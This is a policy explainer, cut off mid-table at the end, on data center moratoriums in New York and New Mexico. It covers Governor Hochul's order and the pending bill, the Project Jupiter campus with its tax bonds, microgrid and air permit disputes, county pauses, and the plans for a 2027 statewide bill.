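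New York is a small data center market, so critics can reasonably ask what a moratorium there accomplishes. Only four hyperscale data centers were operating in the state when Hochul signed the order. Inside Climate News reported that the real estate company Cushman & Wakefield counted 657 megawatts of operating capacity in the New York–New Jersey market at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia.

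New York's data center market could grow much larger. Hochul's order cites nearly 12 gigawatts (12,000 megawatts) of data center requests to join the state's grid as of May 2026, including more than 8 gigawatts requested in 2025. The total is about 18 times the capacity that the New York–New Jersey market had in operation, and slightly more than that of all the data centers running in Virginia. The Office of Senator Kristen Gonzalez's *The NY Fights AI Data Centers Tour* puts the demand at nearly double that of all New York households.

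Developers will not build all 12 gigawatts they have requested, but even a tenth would add 1,200 megawatts in New York, nearly twice what the two-state market operated in 2025. Melanie Sachs's argument for acting early in Maine therefore applies to New York too.

Darrell West, who studies technology policy at the Brookings Institution, called New York a "trendsetter state" and expected other states to follow. But by early December, no other governor had ordered a similar statewide halt.

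### The impact study so far

The Public Service Commission was already reviewing how data centers, factories and other large users connect to the grid. Best Law Firms' *NYPSC Institutes Proceeding on Large-Load Interconnection Reform* says the proceeding is meant to modernize connection rules while protecting ratepayers and keeping the grid reliable. The state made Hochul's impact study part of this proceeding, which avoided opening a separate one but led to a dispute over what the study would examine.

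In mid-September, the commission published a draft scope, which sets out the subjects the study will cover. It lists water supplies, air quality, noise and public health as well as electricity costs, according to *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026). Krueger, Kelles and 54 other legislators objected to the 30-day comment period and the lack of public hearings, and asked for 120 days and five hearings, according to the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026). The bill has similar requirements, but for the draft study rather than the scope. The commission extended the comment period by two weeks, to November 4, the day after the election.

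On that day, 24 groups told the commission that the scope was too narrow. readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026), a release from the environmental law group Earthjustice, gives their main objection, which is that the study would assess the effects of new grid connection rules, not of data centers as a whole. If a data center would be built under either the old rules or the new ones, a study of the rules might treat its noise and water use as unchanged. The study could therefore leave out much of what residents want to know, even if its scope mentions noise and water. New York City submitted similar criticism.

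The Sierra Club wants the commission to also study data centers that generate their own power, because developers could build gas plants that serve their sites directly, according to *New York reviews AI data centers as report warns of a rush* (2026).

The commission held a technical conference on October 28. Earthjustice said the presenters assumed that fossil fuels would power new data centers until between 2035 and 2040. On November 16, Earthjustice asked for a second conference on renewable power, according to readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026). The request is relevant to the dispute over the bill, which would require one-third renewable electricity by 2030. Neither side can use the state's study to settle whether that is possible unless the study tests it.

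At the start of December, the study was still in its early stages. The commission has to settle the scope, and the Department of Public Service then has to publish a draft statement, take public comments, hold a hearing and write the final version and findings. That is a lot of work to finish by July 2027. But some opponents of data centers are more worried that the study will be rushed than that it will be delayed. In *Gov. Hochul*, Climate Families NY accuses the governor of hurrying a "shoddy environmental review that would end the moratorium." Each extra month of study prolongs the pause, which helps the campaigners and hurts developers, and the order gives developers no date they can count on.

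### The bill in December 2026

As of December 2, Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill. Gonzalez and more than 100 supporters rallied for it in Manhattan that day, and Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, described it as still making its way to the governor's desk.

Such a delay is normal in New York. *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) explains that the legislature passed more than 750 bills in 2026 and that the governor's office calls them up in batches. Hochul often leaves the most controversial bills until late in the year. She had finished a batch of 61 by November 23, according to *Full list* (Clark, 2026). She won re-election that month, so she no longer has to decide with an election approaching.

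If Hochul signs the bill in December, its one-year halt will run until December 2027, and the limit for new permits will fall from 50 megawatts to 20. Her order will remain in force unless she withdraws it. Two agencies will then study many of the same effects on different schedules. Hochul could avoid some of this overlap by asking legislative leaders to agree to amendments before she signs, a common practice in New York.

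A veto would leave only the governor's order in place. The bill received 44 votes in the Senate and 102 in the Assembly in June, enough to override a veto, which requires two-thirds of all elected members in each house, or 42 senators and 100 Assembly members. But the legislature's two-year term ends on December 31, so members would have to return to Albany before then and supporters would have to keep nearly all of those votes. Otherwise, they would have to introduce a new bill in 2027.

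## Project Jupiter and local resistance in New Mexico

Project Jupiter is an AI data center campus under construction at Santa Teresa, New Mexico, a few miles from El Paso, Texas, and the Mexican border. Oracle is renting the campus to supply computing power to OpenAI. In September 2025, Doña Ana County approved up to $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds, which exempt the project from property tax. The developers started building before the state had decided whether to permit the project's power plant, and in November 2026 the completed buildings still had no electricity. Three other New Mexico counties have paused data centers, and four legislators plan to introduce a statewide moratorium in 2027.

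### The campus, its water and its jobs

BorderPlex Digital Assets and the Denver company Stack Infrastructure are developing the campus together, according to Construction Reporter's *Denied Land for Natural Gas Pipeline, Project Jupiter Set to Be Focus*. Acoma, LLC filed the first applications for air permits, and Yucca Growth Infrastructure filed the current one.

The construction area covers 789 acres, or about 1.2 square miles, according to El Chuqueño's *The Santa Teresa Data Center*. The planned power plant could produce up to 2,450 megawatts, enough for about 2 million average homes, which is more than twice as many as New Mexico has.

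To save water, the developers plan to use closed-loop cooling, which circulates the same water through sealed pipes to carry heat away from the computers. They say the system will need little water after one initial fill. Burnett (2026), in *Worries over water as a giant data center moves*, reported for NPR that the developers also say the area has plenty of water for the project, but some residents are skeptical. The project also needs water for construction. In October 2025, the state issued an emergency authorization to use a new well for that purpose, and opponents later challenged the authorization in court.

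In April 2026, the companies behind Project Jupiter promised 4,000 construction jobs, 1,500 permanent jobs and $416.9 million in community commitments. That is at least ten times as many permanent jobs as a large data center usually provides, but the project will have several buildings and its own power plant. *New Mexico puts $3M into Project Jupiter jobs in Santa Teresa* (D'Ammassa, 2026) reports that the state is contributing more than $3 million to train 95 hires, or about $32,000 per worker.

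It is hard to tell how many of the jobs have gone to local people. State Representative Micaela Lara Cadena, a Democrat whose district is in Doña Ana County, told a legislative committee that she had seen no New Mexico license plates in the construction site's parking lots. The companies had promised the county a jobs report by July 31, but the county had not given a copy to The New Mexican, a Santa Fe newspaper that covered the meeting.

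Oracle told the county commissioners in September that the number of jobs at the site had grown. In October it announced that it had awarded more than $994 million in contracts in New Mexico (Lopez, 2026, *Oracle awards nearly $1 billion in contracts to New Mexico businesses*). The contract total does not resolve Lara Cadena's complaint, because a local contractor can bring in workers from Texas. License plates also do not show where everyone on the site lives. A public report on workers' home addresses and wages would be better evidence than either.

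### How the $165 billion bond works

An industrial revenue bond lets a New Mexico county exempt a private project from property tax by becoming its legal owner. The county issues the bonds, and the company or one of its affiliates often buys them. The money pays for the buildings and equipment, which the county owns and leases to the company. The company's rent covers the payments on the bonds, so a company that holds the bonds is largely paying itself. The exemption lasts until the lease ends and the company takes ownership.

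The $165 billion therefore limits how much private investment can receive this treatment. The county does not spend or lend that money, and its taxpayers do not have to repay the bonds if the project fails. The public cost is the property tax that the county, schools and other local bodies do not collect.

In place of property tax, the developers agreed to pay the county $360 million over 30 years, an average of $12 million a year. Whether that is a good price depends on what the campus is worth. As an illustration, if the buildings and computers were worth $10 billion in a given year and the tax rate were 1%, the tax would be $100 million, so a $12 million payment would save the developers $88 million. If the payment were fixed, they would save even more by filling the campus with far more expensive equipment.

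Supporters can reply that the county would have received neither the tax nor the payments if the developers had gone elsewhere. That risk is real, since South Dakota lost a proposed data center in Deuel County after refusing tax breaks, but it does not show that Doña Ana County had to accept these terms.

### The county's vote

The commissioners approved the bonds 4 to 1 on September 19, 2025. In the KSFR interview *State lawmakers plan data center moratorium bill for 2027 legislative session*, Lara Cadena said the public had less than 30 days' notice and the application was still a draft with many pages missing. She and three other legislators also said hundreds of pages of documents were blank or marked as drafts, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *State Lawmakers To Introduce Data Center Moratorium In Upcoming Legislative Session*.

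When Lara Cadena asked some commissioners how they could vote without an environmental impact statement, they told her the county's lawyers had said they did not need one. The lawyers were probably right, since New Mexico, unlike California and New York, has no general law requiring such a study. But that does not explain why the commissioners could not wait for finished documents before committing the county to a 30-year agreement. The documents still had blank terms, which residents could not check.

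Residents also did not know who would use the campus. Lara Cadena says county officials were "really mysterious" about the tenant before the vote, and the public learned days after it that the tenant was Oracle. Developers often keep a tenant's name secret while they negotiate for land and power. But by the vote, the name mattered to anyone judging whether the tenant could keep the project's promises.

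Some residents sued the county over the approval, partly under the state's Open Meetings Act, which requires public bodies to announce their meetings and generally to make decisions in public. The lawsuits did not stop construction.

### The microgrid loophole

New Mexico's Energy Transition Act of 2019 requires investor-owned utilities to get 50% of the electricity they sell from renewable sources by 2030 and 80% by 2040. By 2045, all of it must be carbon-free. If Project Jupiter bought its electricity from the local utility, those targets would apply to that electricity too.

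Project Jupiter's developers plan to build a microgrid, which would power the campus from its own generators. In 2025, legislators added a microgrid amendment to House Bill 93, a bill about advanced grid technology. Lara Cadena told KSFR that the amendment lets companies generate their own power without following the Energy Transition Act. She supported the rest of the bill but blamed "dishonest lobbying" for the amendment, which she and other critics call the microgrid loophole. Companies still need an air quality permit, which limits pollution but does not require any renewable power.

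Oracle presents the separate power supply as a benefit to residents. In March 2026, Oracle senior vice president Josh Pitcock wrote that the campus would run independently of the local grid and not affect residents' electricity bills, and that Oracle would pay all of its energy costs (Pitcock 2026, *Building a Sustainable Future in New Mexico*). Oklahoma's new law exempts companies that generate their own power from its large-load rules for much the same reason. In New Mexico, the arrangement protects other customers from the cost of new power plants, but it also puts a very large source of emissions outside the state's main climate law.

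The developers first planned two natural gas microgrids. Lara Cadena put their combined capacity at almost 4,000 megawatts and their greenhouse gas emissions at almost 13 million tons a year. Truthout's *Secretive New Mexico Data Center Plan Races Forward Despite Community Pushback* reports up to 14 million tons of carbon dioxide.

After months of opposition, Oracle and BorderPlex announced in April 2026 that they would build a single microgrid with fuel cells from Bloom Energy, News From The States reported. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, which greatly reduces the pollutants that form smog. They can run on hydrogen or biogas, but the permit documents show that Project Jupiter's will use natural gas, according to KANW's *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit* (2026). Fuel cells that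 run on natural gas still release carbon dioxide.

The revised plant is projected to emit 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, about twice as much as Albuquerque (D’Ammassa (2026), in *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*). That is roughly a quarter less than the first plan. But if Lara Cadena's figure for the original capacity is right, the plant's capacity also fell by more than a third, which could account for the whole reduction in emissions. The stronger argument for fuel cells is that they would produce less of the pollution that harms nearby residents.

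Lara Cadena questions that benefit too. She says nobody has used fuel cells at anywhere near this scale, and that the developers based their emissions estimates on installations as small as 1/367 the size of the planned one. Because fuel cells come in standard units, emissions from a small installation can be a reasonable guide to those from a larger one, but a small test does not show how thousands of units will perform together over many years.

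Oracle has acknowledged that the change of plan damaged its credibility. In *We've Overhauled Project Jupiter's Power Plan* (2026), Julia Robin, who heads infrastructure planning for Oracle's cloud business, wrote that residents kept asking how they could believe the company when its story had changed. She called that "a fair question".

### Building before the air permit

The New Mexico Environment Department decides whether the power plant gets an air quality permit. In December 2025, it ruled the first applications incomplete (KANW, 2025). The New Mexico Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit, complained that the developer had redacted large parts of them, making it hard for the public to comment (Buffalo's Fire's *NM Environmental Law Center calls for greater access to Project Jupiter*, 2025).

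The New Mexico Environment Department received more than 7,000 comments on Project Jupiter's air permit applications. In March 2026, it agreed to hold a public hearing and moved its decision from April to July, according to *NM environment officials will hold public hearing on Project Jupiter air permits* (Prokop, 2026). The project's switch to fuel cells then required a new application, and the department scheduled a hearing on it for October 19.

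The developers continued to build the campus, and the four legislators criticized them for doing so without the air permits needed for the power plant. *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026) reports that the developers had a federal water discharge permit for the construction site from October 2, 2025, and had not started work on the microgrid itself a year later. The legislators' complaint is therefore about the order of work, since the buildings would be of little use if the state refused the air permits.

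That choice increased the pressure on the department. Jennifer Bradfute, a lawyer for Yucca Growth Infrastructure, argued for a hearing as soon as possible, News From The States reported. She said her client would lose $325 million a month starting in November and warned that the project would begin to abandon job opportunities in the state. These losses would be real, but they would result partly from the developers' decision to build first, and they have no bearing on whether the plant's emissions would be acceptable.

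### The gas pipeline and the state Supreme Court

The fuel cells also need gas. In January 2026, the pipeline company Energy Transfer asked federal regulators to approve a line called the Green Chile Project, according to KANW's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026). Part of the route crossed state land. Stephanie Garcia Richard, the state's elected land commissioner, refused permission and called the burden on water, other natural resources and the surrounding community "extreme."

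The state refused the pipeline route twice, and the expected start of service moved from August 2026 to February 1, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*). Garcia Richard was acting for the state as a landowner, so she did not need a moratorium to refuse. Energy Transfer could still look for a route that avoided state land.

The uncertain gas supply helped opponents in court. New Energy Economy, an environmental group, petitioned the New Mexico Supreme Court to stop the air permit case while the pipeline lacked clearance. On August 23, the court unanimously paused both the case and the emergency authorization for the construction well, according to *New Mexico Supreme Court pauses Project Jupiter water well drilling* (Lopez, 2026). The next day, the hearing officer in the permit case, whose role opponents had contested, recused himself.

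State Attorney General Raúl Torrez filed in support of the challenges (Salas, *NM attorney general files support for petitions challenging Project Jupiter*, 2026). On September 1, the state Supreme Court refused the developers' request to restart part of the permit case (Bowling, *New Mexico's top court denies Project Jupiter request*, 2026). But on September 17, it rejected two challenges (KSFR, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*, 2026) and voted unanimously to lift the pause on permitting (Salas, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*, 2026), which returned the permit decision to the department.

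A new hearing officer set the hearing for December 7 in Sunland Park, with the first day reserved for public comment (Bowling, 2026, *Data center Project Jupiter air quality permit hearing set for early December*). *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (Searchlight New Mexico, 2026) reports that the schedule was in dispute by late October, and that neither the department nor the hearing officer would rule on whether it was realistic.

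In early November, the department and the developers asked to postpone the hearing. Gentin (2026) reported in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* that this was the first time the developers had wanted to delay the permit. The request was a reversal after Bradfute's warning about losses of $325 million a month. But the pipeline was not due until February at the earliest, so a permit in December would probably not have let the developers run the plant right away.

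### Socorro County's untested developer

In Socorro County, about an hour south of Albuquerque, the chief executive of a Canadian technology company proposed a data center and solar array on 10,000 acres, in partnership with New Mexico Tech, a university. The site is nearly 13 times the size of Project Jupiter's construction area, though solar panels would take up much of the land. The news outlet Source NM found that neither the executive nor the company had ever successfully built a data center.

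The county's elected leaders adopted a one-year moratorium on data centers and related infrastructure in June 2026 (Bowling, 2026, *Climate advocacy org urges New Mexico leaders to adopt data center moratorium*).

The risk with an untested developer, as opposed to a company like Oracle, is that it may obtain land and public support for a project it cannot finance, or leave a site half-built. A county can guard against this without a moratorium by requiring proof of financing and a deposit to cover the cost of clearing an abandoned site. Such rules take time to write, and the one-year pause gives Socorro County time to write them before it has an application to decide.

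### Santa Fe County lowers its limit

Santa Fe County had no data center proposals when its commissioners unanimously adopted an 18-month moratorium on June 30, 2026. It took effect immediately and stops the county from issuing development permits while staff write rules on water, energy, noise and other subjects. Commissioner Lisa Cacari Stone, one of its two sponsors, said she had been watching Project Jupiter and the proposal in Socorro County. *Santa Fe County becomes latest New Mexico community to adopt data center* (Bowling, 2026) quotes her as saying, "This is about prevention, not prohibition forever."

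An earlier draft covered only data centers of 100 megawatts or more. The commissioners lowered the threshold to 1 megawatt because a developer could otherwise have avoided the moratorium by proposing a 99-megawatt data center, which would still use as much power as about 82,000 homes.

Any size limit encourages developers to design data centers that fall just below it, but one just under the new limit would use only about 1% as much power as the 99-megawatt design. The low limit also makes it impractical to split a large campus into several small projects. However, it means the moratorium can also stop a modest data center that serves local businesses or a hospital.

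Bianca Sopoci-Belknap, who co-directs the environmental group Earth Care, told the commissioners that many New Mexico counties lack Santa Fe County's resources and could use its rules as a model. Searchlight New Mexico reported that Sierra County has also adopted a moratorium.

### Raton's postponed decision

Raton, a town of about 6,000 people near the Colorado border, considered a moratorium after signing a memorandum of understanding with a data center developer. By July 1, town leaders had postponed the decision. Such a memorandum usually sets out what both sides intend without committing the town to approve a project, so it would not necessarily prevent a moratorium. But it makes the decision more awkward than in Santa Fe County, because Raton's leaders would be pausing a project they had agreed to explore.

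## New Mexico's moratorium bill for the 2027 session

Four Democratic legislators plan to introduce a statewide moratorium on large data centers in the New Mexico legislature, which meets for 60 days starting January 19, 2027. As of early December 2026, legislators had not decided how long it should last or what rules should follow it. Governor-elect Deb Haaland, also a Democrat, has promised to order a pause on her first day in office, so New Mexico could have a moratorium before legislators vote on one. Republican critics want to know how many jobs and how much tax revenue the state would lose under a pause, and some energy officials see data centers as a way to pay for a better grid.

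### The July announcement

Representatives Micaela Lara Cadena, Angelica Rubio and Eleanor Chávez and Senator Carrie Hamblen announced plans for a statewide moratorium bill on July 2, 2026. All but Chávez, who is from Albuquerque, come from Doña Ana County, where Project Jupiter is under construction. *New Mexico lawmakers announce proposed statewide moratorium on data centers* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that the bill would prohibit new "large-scale" data centers while the state develops a framework for evaluating water use, energy demand, emissions, effects on ratepayers and benefits to communities. Rubio said the state should stop approving data centers "before we understand what we are saying yes to."

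A framework for evaluating projects might only require developers to report their expected water use, as some of California's new laws do, or it might set limits and bar any project that exceeds them. Lara Cadena appears to want limits, since she said all industries should meet the state's clean energy standards and "operate within our scarce water realities."

The sponsors used Project Jupiter as their main example. Lara Cadena said the county officials who approved its tax break still could not answer residents' questions about water and emissions. The same week, residents of three New Mexico cities told Source NM that their names had falsely appeared on letters urging the state to approve the project's air permits. Canvassers had approached these residents beforehand.

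The sponsors also want to close the microgrid loophole, which lets companies generate their own power without following the state's renewable energy targets. Senator Jeff Steinborn, a Las Cruces Democrat, co-sponsored SB 235, a bill to regulate microgrids, in the 2026 session. The Senate passed it, but the House never voted on it. A new version could outlast the moratorium. If it applied the state's targets for utilities to microgrids, a campus with its own power plant would need 50% renewable electricity by 2030. A plant that ran entirely on natural gas, like the one Project Jupiter's developers plan, could not comply.

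While promoting SB 235, Steinborn told a Senate committee that the state was in talks with up to a dozen other data centers, Alexander reported in *Lawmaker*. Steinborn had learned this from the state's economic development secretary and gave no details. Many such talks never lead to an application, but they suggest that a statewide pause would affect more projects than the few the public knows about.

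Within six weeks of the announcement, Sierra County's commissioners met to consider a resolution opposing large data centers. News From The States reported that Commissioner Sandy Jones cited the state proposal and suggested a moratorium instead. The commissioners unanimously approved one for 18 months.

### Which data centers the bill would cover

On August 11, Lara Cadena and Rubio presented their plan to the legislature's Science, Technology and Telecommunications Committee in Socorro. This interim committee studies subjects between sessions and cannot pass bills. The sponsors said they still had to decide which data centers to cover and how long the pause should last (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico Democratic lawmakers discuss possibilities for proposed statewide data center moratorium*).

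Representative Joshua Hernandez, a Republican from Rio Rancho, argued that people will keep posting photos and watching videos, and that companies have to store that data somewhere. He asked where everyone's cat pictures would go, which he said was a joke to ease the tension in the room.

The sponsors replied that a data center for cloud storage often needs far less energy than a hyperscale AI campus, whose developer may propose to build its own power supply. A pause on new projects would also leave existing data centers running, including the Los Lunas campus that Meta has used for Facebook since 2019. Hernandez's point is therefore an objection to a pause that also stops ordinary storage sites, but not to one limited to the largest AI projects. The sponsors had not yet decided which data centers to cover. "We need to figure out how to define data centers," Lara Cadena said.

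They have several ways to do it, each with a weakness:

- **Size.** A limit in megawatts is the easiest to apply. New York's order starts at 50 megawatts, and Maine's bill would have started at 20. But a large storage site could exceed either limit.
- **Purpose.** The bill could name AI training, as South Dakota's failed moratorium did in one of its four tests. But a company can use the same building for storage and AI, and change the mix after the state approves it.
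- **Power supply.** The bill could cover any data center that plans its own power plant. That would fit Project Jupiter, but a developer could avoid the pause by connecting to the grid, where its demand might raise other customers' costs.

Santa Fe County's moratorium applies to data centers of 1 megawatt or more, but the state can more easily justify a higher threshold. A county with no proposals loses little by stopping small data centers for 18 months, while a statewide threshold that low could delay projects in counties that want them.

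### Length and projects under way

By December 2, legislators were discussing how long the moratorium should last and what rules data centers should follow after it ends, according to *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (Gentin and Bates, 2026).

The length of the pause matters more in New Mexico than it would in many states because of the legislature's calendar. The legislature meets for 60 days in odd-numbered years and 30 days in even-numbered ones, and the short sessions are mostly for the budget and subjects the governor chooses to add. If a one-year pause began in June 2027, legislators would have only the short 2028 session to write permanent rules before it ended. They could instead pass the rules together with the pause in 2027, or extend the pause until after the 60-day session of 2029. Two years is a long time for a developer to wait, although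 the pause in Vermont's S.205 would have lasted about four.

The sponsors also have to decide when a project no longer counts as new. The wording matters for projects like Project Jupiter, whose developers have been constructing buildings without an air permit for the power plant. The table applies other states' rules to the project, assuming it still lacks the permit when the pause begins.

| Rule | Where it comes from | Likely effect on Project Jupiter |
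|---|---|---|
| Projects already under construction can continue | New York's bill | It could continue |
| Projects with complete permit applications can continue | New York's order | It could probably continue, since the state has scheduled a hearing on its application |
| Projects with all final permits and utility agreements can continue | South Dakota's bill | It would have to wait |
| No exemption for a project that still needs an approval | Maine's bill | It would have to wait |

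The sponsors describe their bill as a halt to new projects, which suggests that Project Jupiter could continue. If so, the moratorium would not help the residents whose complaints led to it, though the microgrid bill might. If the bill did stop the project, it would put billions of dollars of existing construction at risk and give the project's supporters a reason to fight the whole bill. In Maine, a dispute over exempting one $550 million project led to a veto.

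### What a pause would cost

At the August hearing, Senator Jay Block, a Rio Rancho Republican, asked whether the sponsors had formally analyzed how much investment, construction work and tax revenue the state would lose during the pause. Lara Cadena and Rubio said that the legislation was still evolving and that they would do any necessary analysis before the session, Searchlight New Mexico reported.

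Block's request is reasonable, since the sponsors are asking the state to turn away investment. But nobody can estimate the cost of a pause without knowing its length and which data centers it covers. An analyst would also have to separate projects that would bring New Mexico jobs and revenue later from those it would lose to another state, such as Texas.

The three losses Block named can also differ greatly in size for the same project. Doña Ana County approved bonds for up to $165 billion of investment in Project Jupiter, but the developers' payments to the county average $12 million a year. If a pause drove away a project with similar terms, the county's lost revenue would be much smaller than the lost investment. The state would also lose tax on construction work, along with the workers' wages.

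The legislature's finance staff normally writes a fiscal impact report on each bill after it is introduced, mainly estimating effects on state revenue and agency budgets. That report would answer part of Block's question, but legislators who want a forecast of jobs and private investment would probably need a separate study.

Building data centers has drawbacks that an analysis limited to lost investment would omit. Lara Cadena told the committee that the students at Santa Teresa High School are the group of people closest to Project Jupiter, and that the state needs to know how the project's emissions and heat would affect them. She also said the construction jobs there are not union jobs.

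Rubio compared data centers with oil, gas and other extractive industries, which for generations have promised New Mexicans lasting jobs. The comparison is a useful warning about job forecasts, but it fits public revenue less well, because oil and gas pay for a large part of New Mexico's state budget, while a data center with an industrial revenue bond can avoid much of its local tax.

Hernandez was more concerned that companies would build the same data centers in other states. He said a framework with clear rules on water use, transparency and other subjects made more sense than a moratorium, according to KRWG's *Data center moratorium may come up in the next legislative session*.

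Hernandez and the sponsors therefore agree that the state needs rules, but disagree about whether developers should get approvals while the state writes those rules. Melanie Sachs and Governor Mills had the same disagreement in Maine. A pause would keep developers from rushing to get approvals under the old rules. That benefit would shrink if the legislature passed detailed rules in March, because the state would then need extra time only for its agencies to put them into effect. South Dakota and Oklahoma passed their electricity rules without a pause.

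### Whether data centers could pay for the grid

In mid-July, energy leaders told legislators that data centers could help modernize New Mexico's outdated grid and meet its renewable energy goals (Bowling, 2026, *Data centers could help modernize New Mexico's electric grid, energy leaders say*). Lara Cadena was among the legislators who objected.

The argument rests on how utilities divide the cost of the grid. Suppose a utility spends $500 million a year on its grid and sells 10 million megawatt-hours of electricity, so each megawatt-hour carries $50 of grid costs. A data center with a steady demand of about 285 megawatts then buys another 2.5 million. The figures are illustrative, and the result depends on how much the utility has to spend to serve the new customer:

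| Situation | Yearly grid cost | Electricity sold (MWh) | Grid cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $500 million | 10 million | $50.00 |
| New lines cost $75 million a year | $575 million | 12.5 million | $46.00 |
| New lines cost $175 million a year | $675 million | 12.5 million | $54.00 |
| The data center leaves after the $75 million expansion | $575 million | 10 million | $57.50 |

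Other customers gain in the second case because the data center pays more toward the grid than it adds in costs. They lose in the last case even though the original expansion was a good deal, which is why contract terms such as exit fees matter. At the July hearing, an energy official said the state's Public Regulation Commission, which regulates utilities, would consider exit fees and other protections for residential customers later in 2026, News From The States reported.

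The official also suggested that the state copy the federal Transmission Facilitation Program, which lets the government agree to buy part of a planned power line's capacity before enough private customers have signed up. The commitment helps the developer borrow money, and the government can resell the capacity later. New Mexico could use this method to build lines for wind and solar power, but the public would bear some of the risk that too few customers sign up. The official recommended state tax credits for renewable energy to replace expiring federal ones, and some public money for geothermal exploration.

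Data centers would help the state meet its renewable energy target only if their operators also added enough renewable supply. In the example, the utility would need 5 million megawatt-hours of renewable electricity to meet the 50% target without the data center, and 6.25 million with it. The company can cover the difference by signing a long-term contract for a new solar farm, but if it only adds demand, the target becomes harder to reach.

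None of this applies to an off-grid campus like Project Jupiter, which would not contribute to the utility's lines or buy its renewable electricity. The energy leaders' argument therefore supports attracting data centers that connect to the grid under strict contracts, but not the kind of project that prompted the moratorium bill.

### Haaland's plan and the governor's race

Term limits barred Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham from running again in 2026. Deb Haaland, a former US interior secretary, ran against Republican Gregg Hull to succeed her. On September 17, Haaland presented an eight-point plan for data centers and promised to issue an executive order on her first day in office to stop new large projects.

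Hull opposed a statewide moratorium and said officials should judge each project individually, according to local needs (Jones, 2026, *Haaland's eight-point plan takes aim at New Mexico's data center boom*). His approach would let willing communities accept a data center. But it depends on local officials having complete information, and Doña Ana County's commissioners approved Project Jupiter based on draft documents.

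The two candidates also argued about campaign donations. Haaland's campaign had accepted the maximum contribution, $12,400, from Oracle America and from each of two Oracle executives. *The Pugilist*, a newsletter Jones cites, put the total at $87,200 or more by including other donors whose details matched those of leaders at Oracle or Clayco, the company building Project Jupiter. Hull called Haaland's announcement an attempt at "damage control" after the public learned of the donations.

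Hull's account of the timing is doubtful because Searchlight New Mexico had already described Haaland as a supporter of a pause when it reported on the donations, the day before she presented her plan. The reports may still have led her to offer more detail or a firmer promise. Haaland said donations would not sway her and she had not yet discussed with her team whether to return them. The donations were a small part of the more than $3.4 million her campaign had raised, but they give critics a reason to watch how she treats Project Jupiter.

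Haaland won the election on November 3 and will be the country's first Native American woman governor (Bowling, *AP declares Democrat Deb Haaland as first female, Native American governor*, 2026). Her victory removed the most obvious obstacle to the bill, a possible veto by Hull.

### What the order could stop

Haaland takes office on January 1, 2027, more than two weeks before the session. She has said her pause would last until the new protections are in place and the state has finished any necessary rulemaking. Buffalo's Fire's *Deb Haaland backs data center moratorium on 'day one' if elected* (2026) gives an earlier end, when legislators approve the regulations. The difference could be many months, because after a law passes, agencies often have to propose detailed rules, hold hearings and then adopt the rules. If the legislature passed nothing in 2027, the pause would have no clear end.

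An order from Haaland, like Governor Hochul's in New York, could direct only the agencies she controls. She will appoint the head of the environment department, which issues air permits, and the state engineer, who administers water rights. She cannot order a county to refuse a building permit or an industrial revenue bond, and the separately elected land commissioner decides who may use state land. A developer could therefore start constructing buildings during the pause while waiting for state permits, much as Project Jupiter's developers did.

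State air quality law also sets deadlines for permit decisions. A developer might argue in court that the environment department cannot delay a complete application indefinitely on the governor's instructions. A statute could remove that conflict and also bind counties, so the legislators' bill would still matter after Haaland signed an order.

### Two proposals for the permanent rules

A week after Haaland presented her plan, US Representative Teresa Leger Fernández, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a moratorium until companies meet six principles. Leger Fernández has no vote in the state legislature, but her principles overlap with Haaland's plan and show which rules leading Democrats might support. The table draws on Jones's report of Haaland's plan and on *U.S. Rep. Teresa Leger Fernández wants New Mexico to hit pause* (Jones, 2026).

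| Subject | Haaland | Leger Fernández |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Closed-loop systems | No harm to water resources in the area |
| Electricity | Developers build their own renewable energy and meet zero-carbon standards | Developers pay their own costs and meet the state's renewable and zero-carbon requirements |
| Local role | Developers consult communities and tribes | Developers consult communities and get their approval before permitting and construction |
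| Jobs | New Mexico workers, with union jobs, prevailing wages and apprenticeships | Well-paid union jobs |
| Public money | Developers repay state business aid if they do not meet the standards | No taxpayer subsidies |
| Cleanup | Developers post decommissioning bonds | Not among the six principles |

A decommissioning bond guarantees money to clear a site if its owner abandons it. It is unrelated to an industrial revenue bond. Haaland's plan also covers air, habitat, noise and light pollution.

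The two plans differ most on local consent. Under Leger Fernández's principles, a community could refuse a project. Haaland would require only consultation, but she said the state rules would be a minimum and counties could adopt stricter ones or ban data centers. If a county wanted a project and a community within it did not, the community would therefore have more power under Leger Fernández's plan, depending on how the law defined "community."

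Haaland and Leger Fernández also differ on subsidies. Haaland would let developers that met the standards keep state aid. Leger Fernández would allow no taxpayer subsidies, which might rule out county property tax exemptions like Project Jupiter's. Haaland's repayment rule covers state business aid, so legislators would have to broaden it to include county tax breaks.

Project Jupiter's developers already plan to use closed-loop cooling, but their gas-powered fuel cells could not meet a zero-carbon standard, so the energy rules would change a similar project much more than the water rules would. Requiring developers to build their own renewable energy would reduce emissions, but it might also reduce what data centers contribute to the shared grid. Legislators would have to decide whether a developer could instead pay for renewable power that a utility delivers.

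### The bill's path and timetable

Legislators can usually file bills from early January, before the session opens. Presiding officers send each bill to one or more committees, which can amend it, reject it or never vote on it. A bill that clears its committees goes to the full chamber for a vote and, if it passes, through the same process in the other chamber. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the governor.

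The majority leader in each chamber has considerable influence over which bills reach a floor vote. Linda Trujillo is the new Senate majority leader, and data centers will almost certainly be part of the agenda she leads, according to *NM Senate majority leader discusses proposed upcoming data center legislation* (Johnson, 2026). She is not among the four legislators who announced the moratorium. Scheduling matters because a bill can pass the Senate and still die without a House vote, as SB 235 did in 2026.

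The state constitution and the legislature's usual deadlines give the following timetable.

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1 | Haaland takes office and can issue her order |
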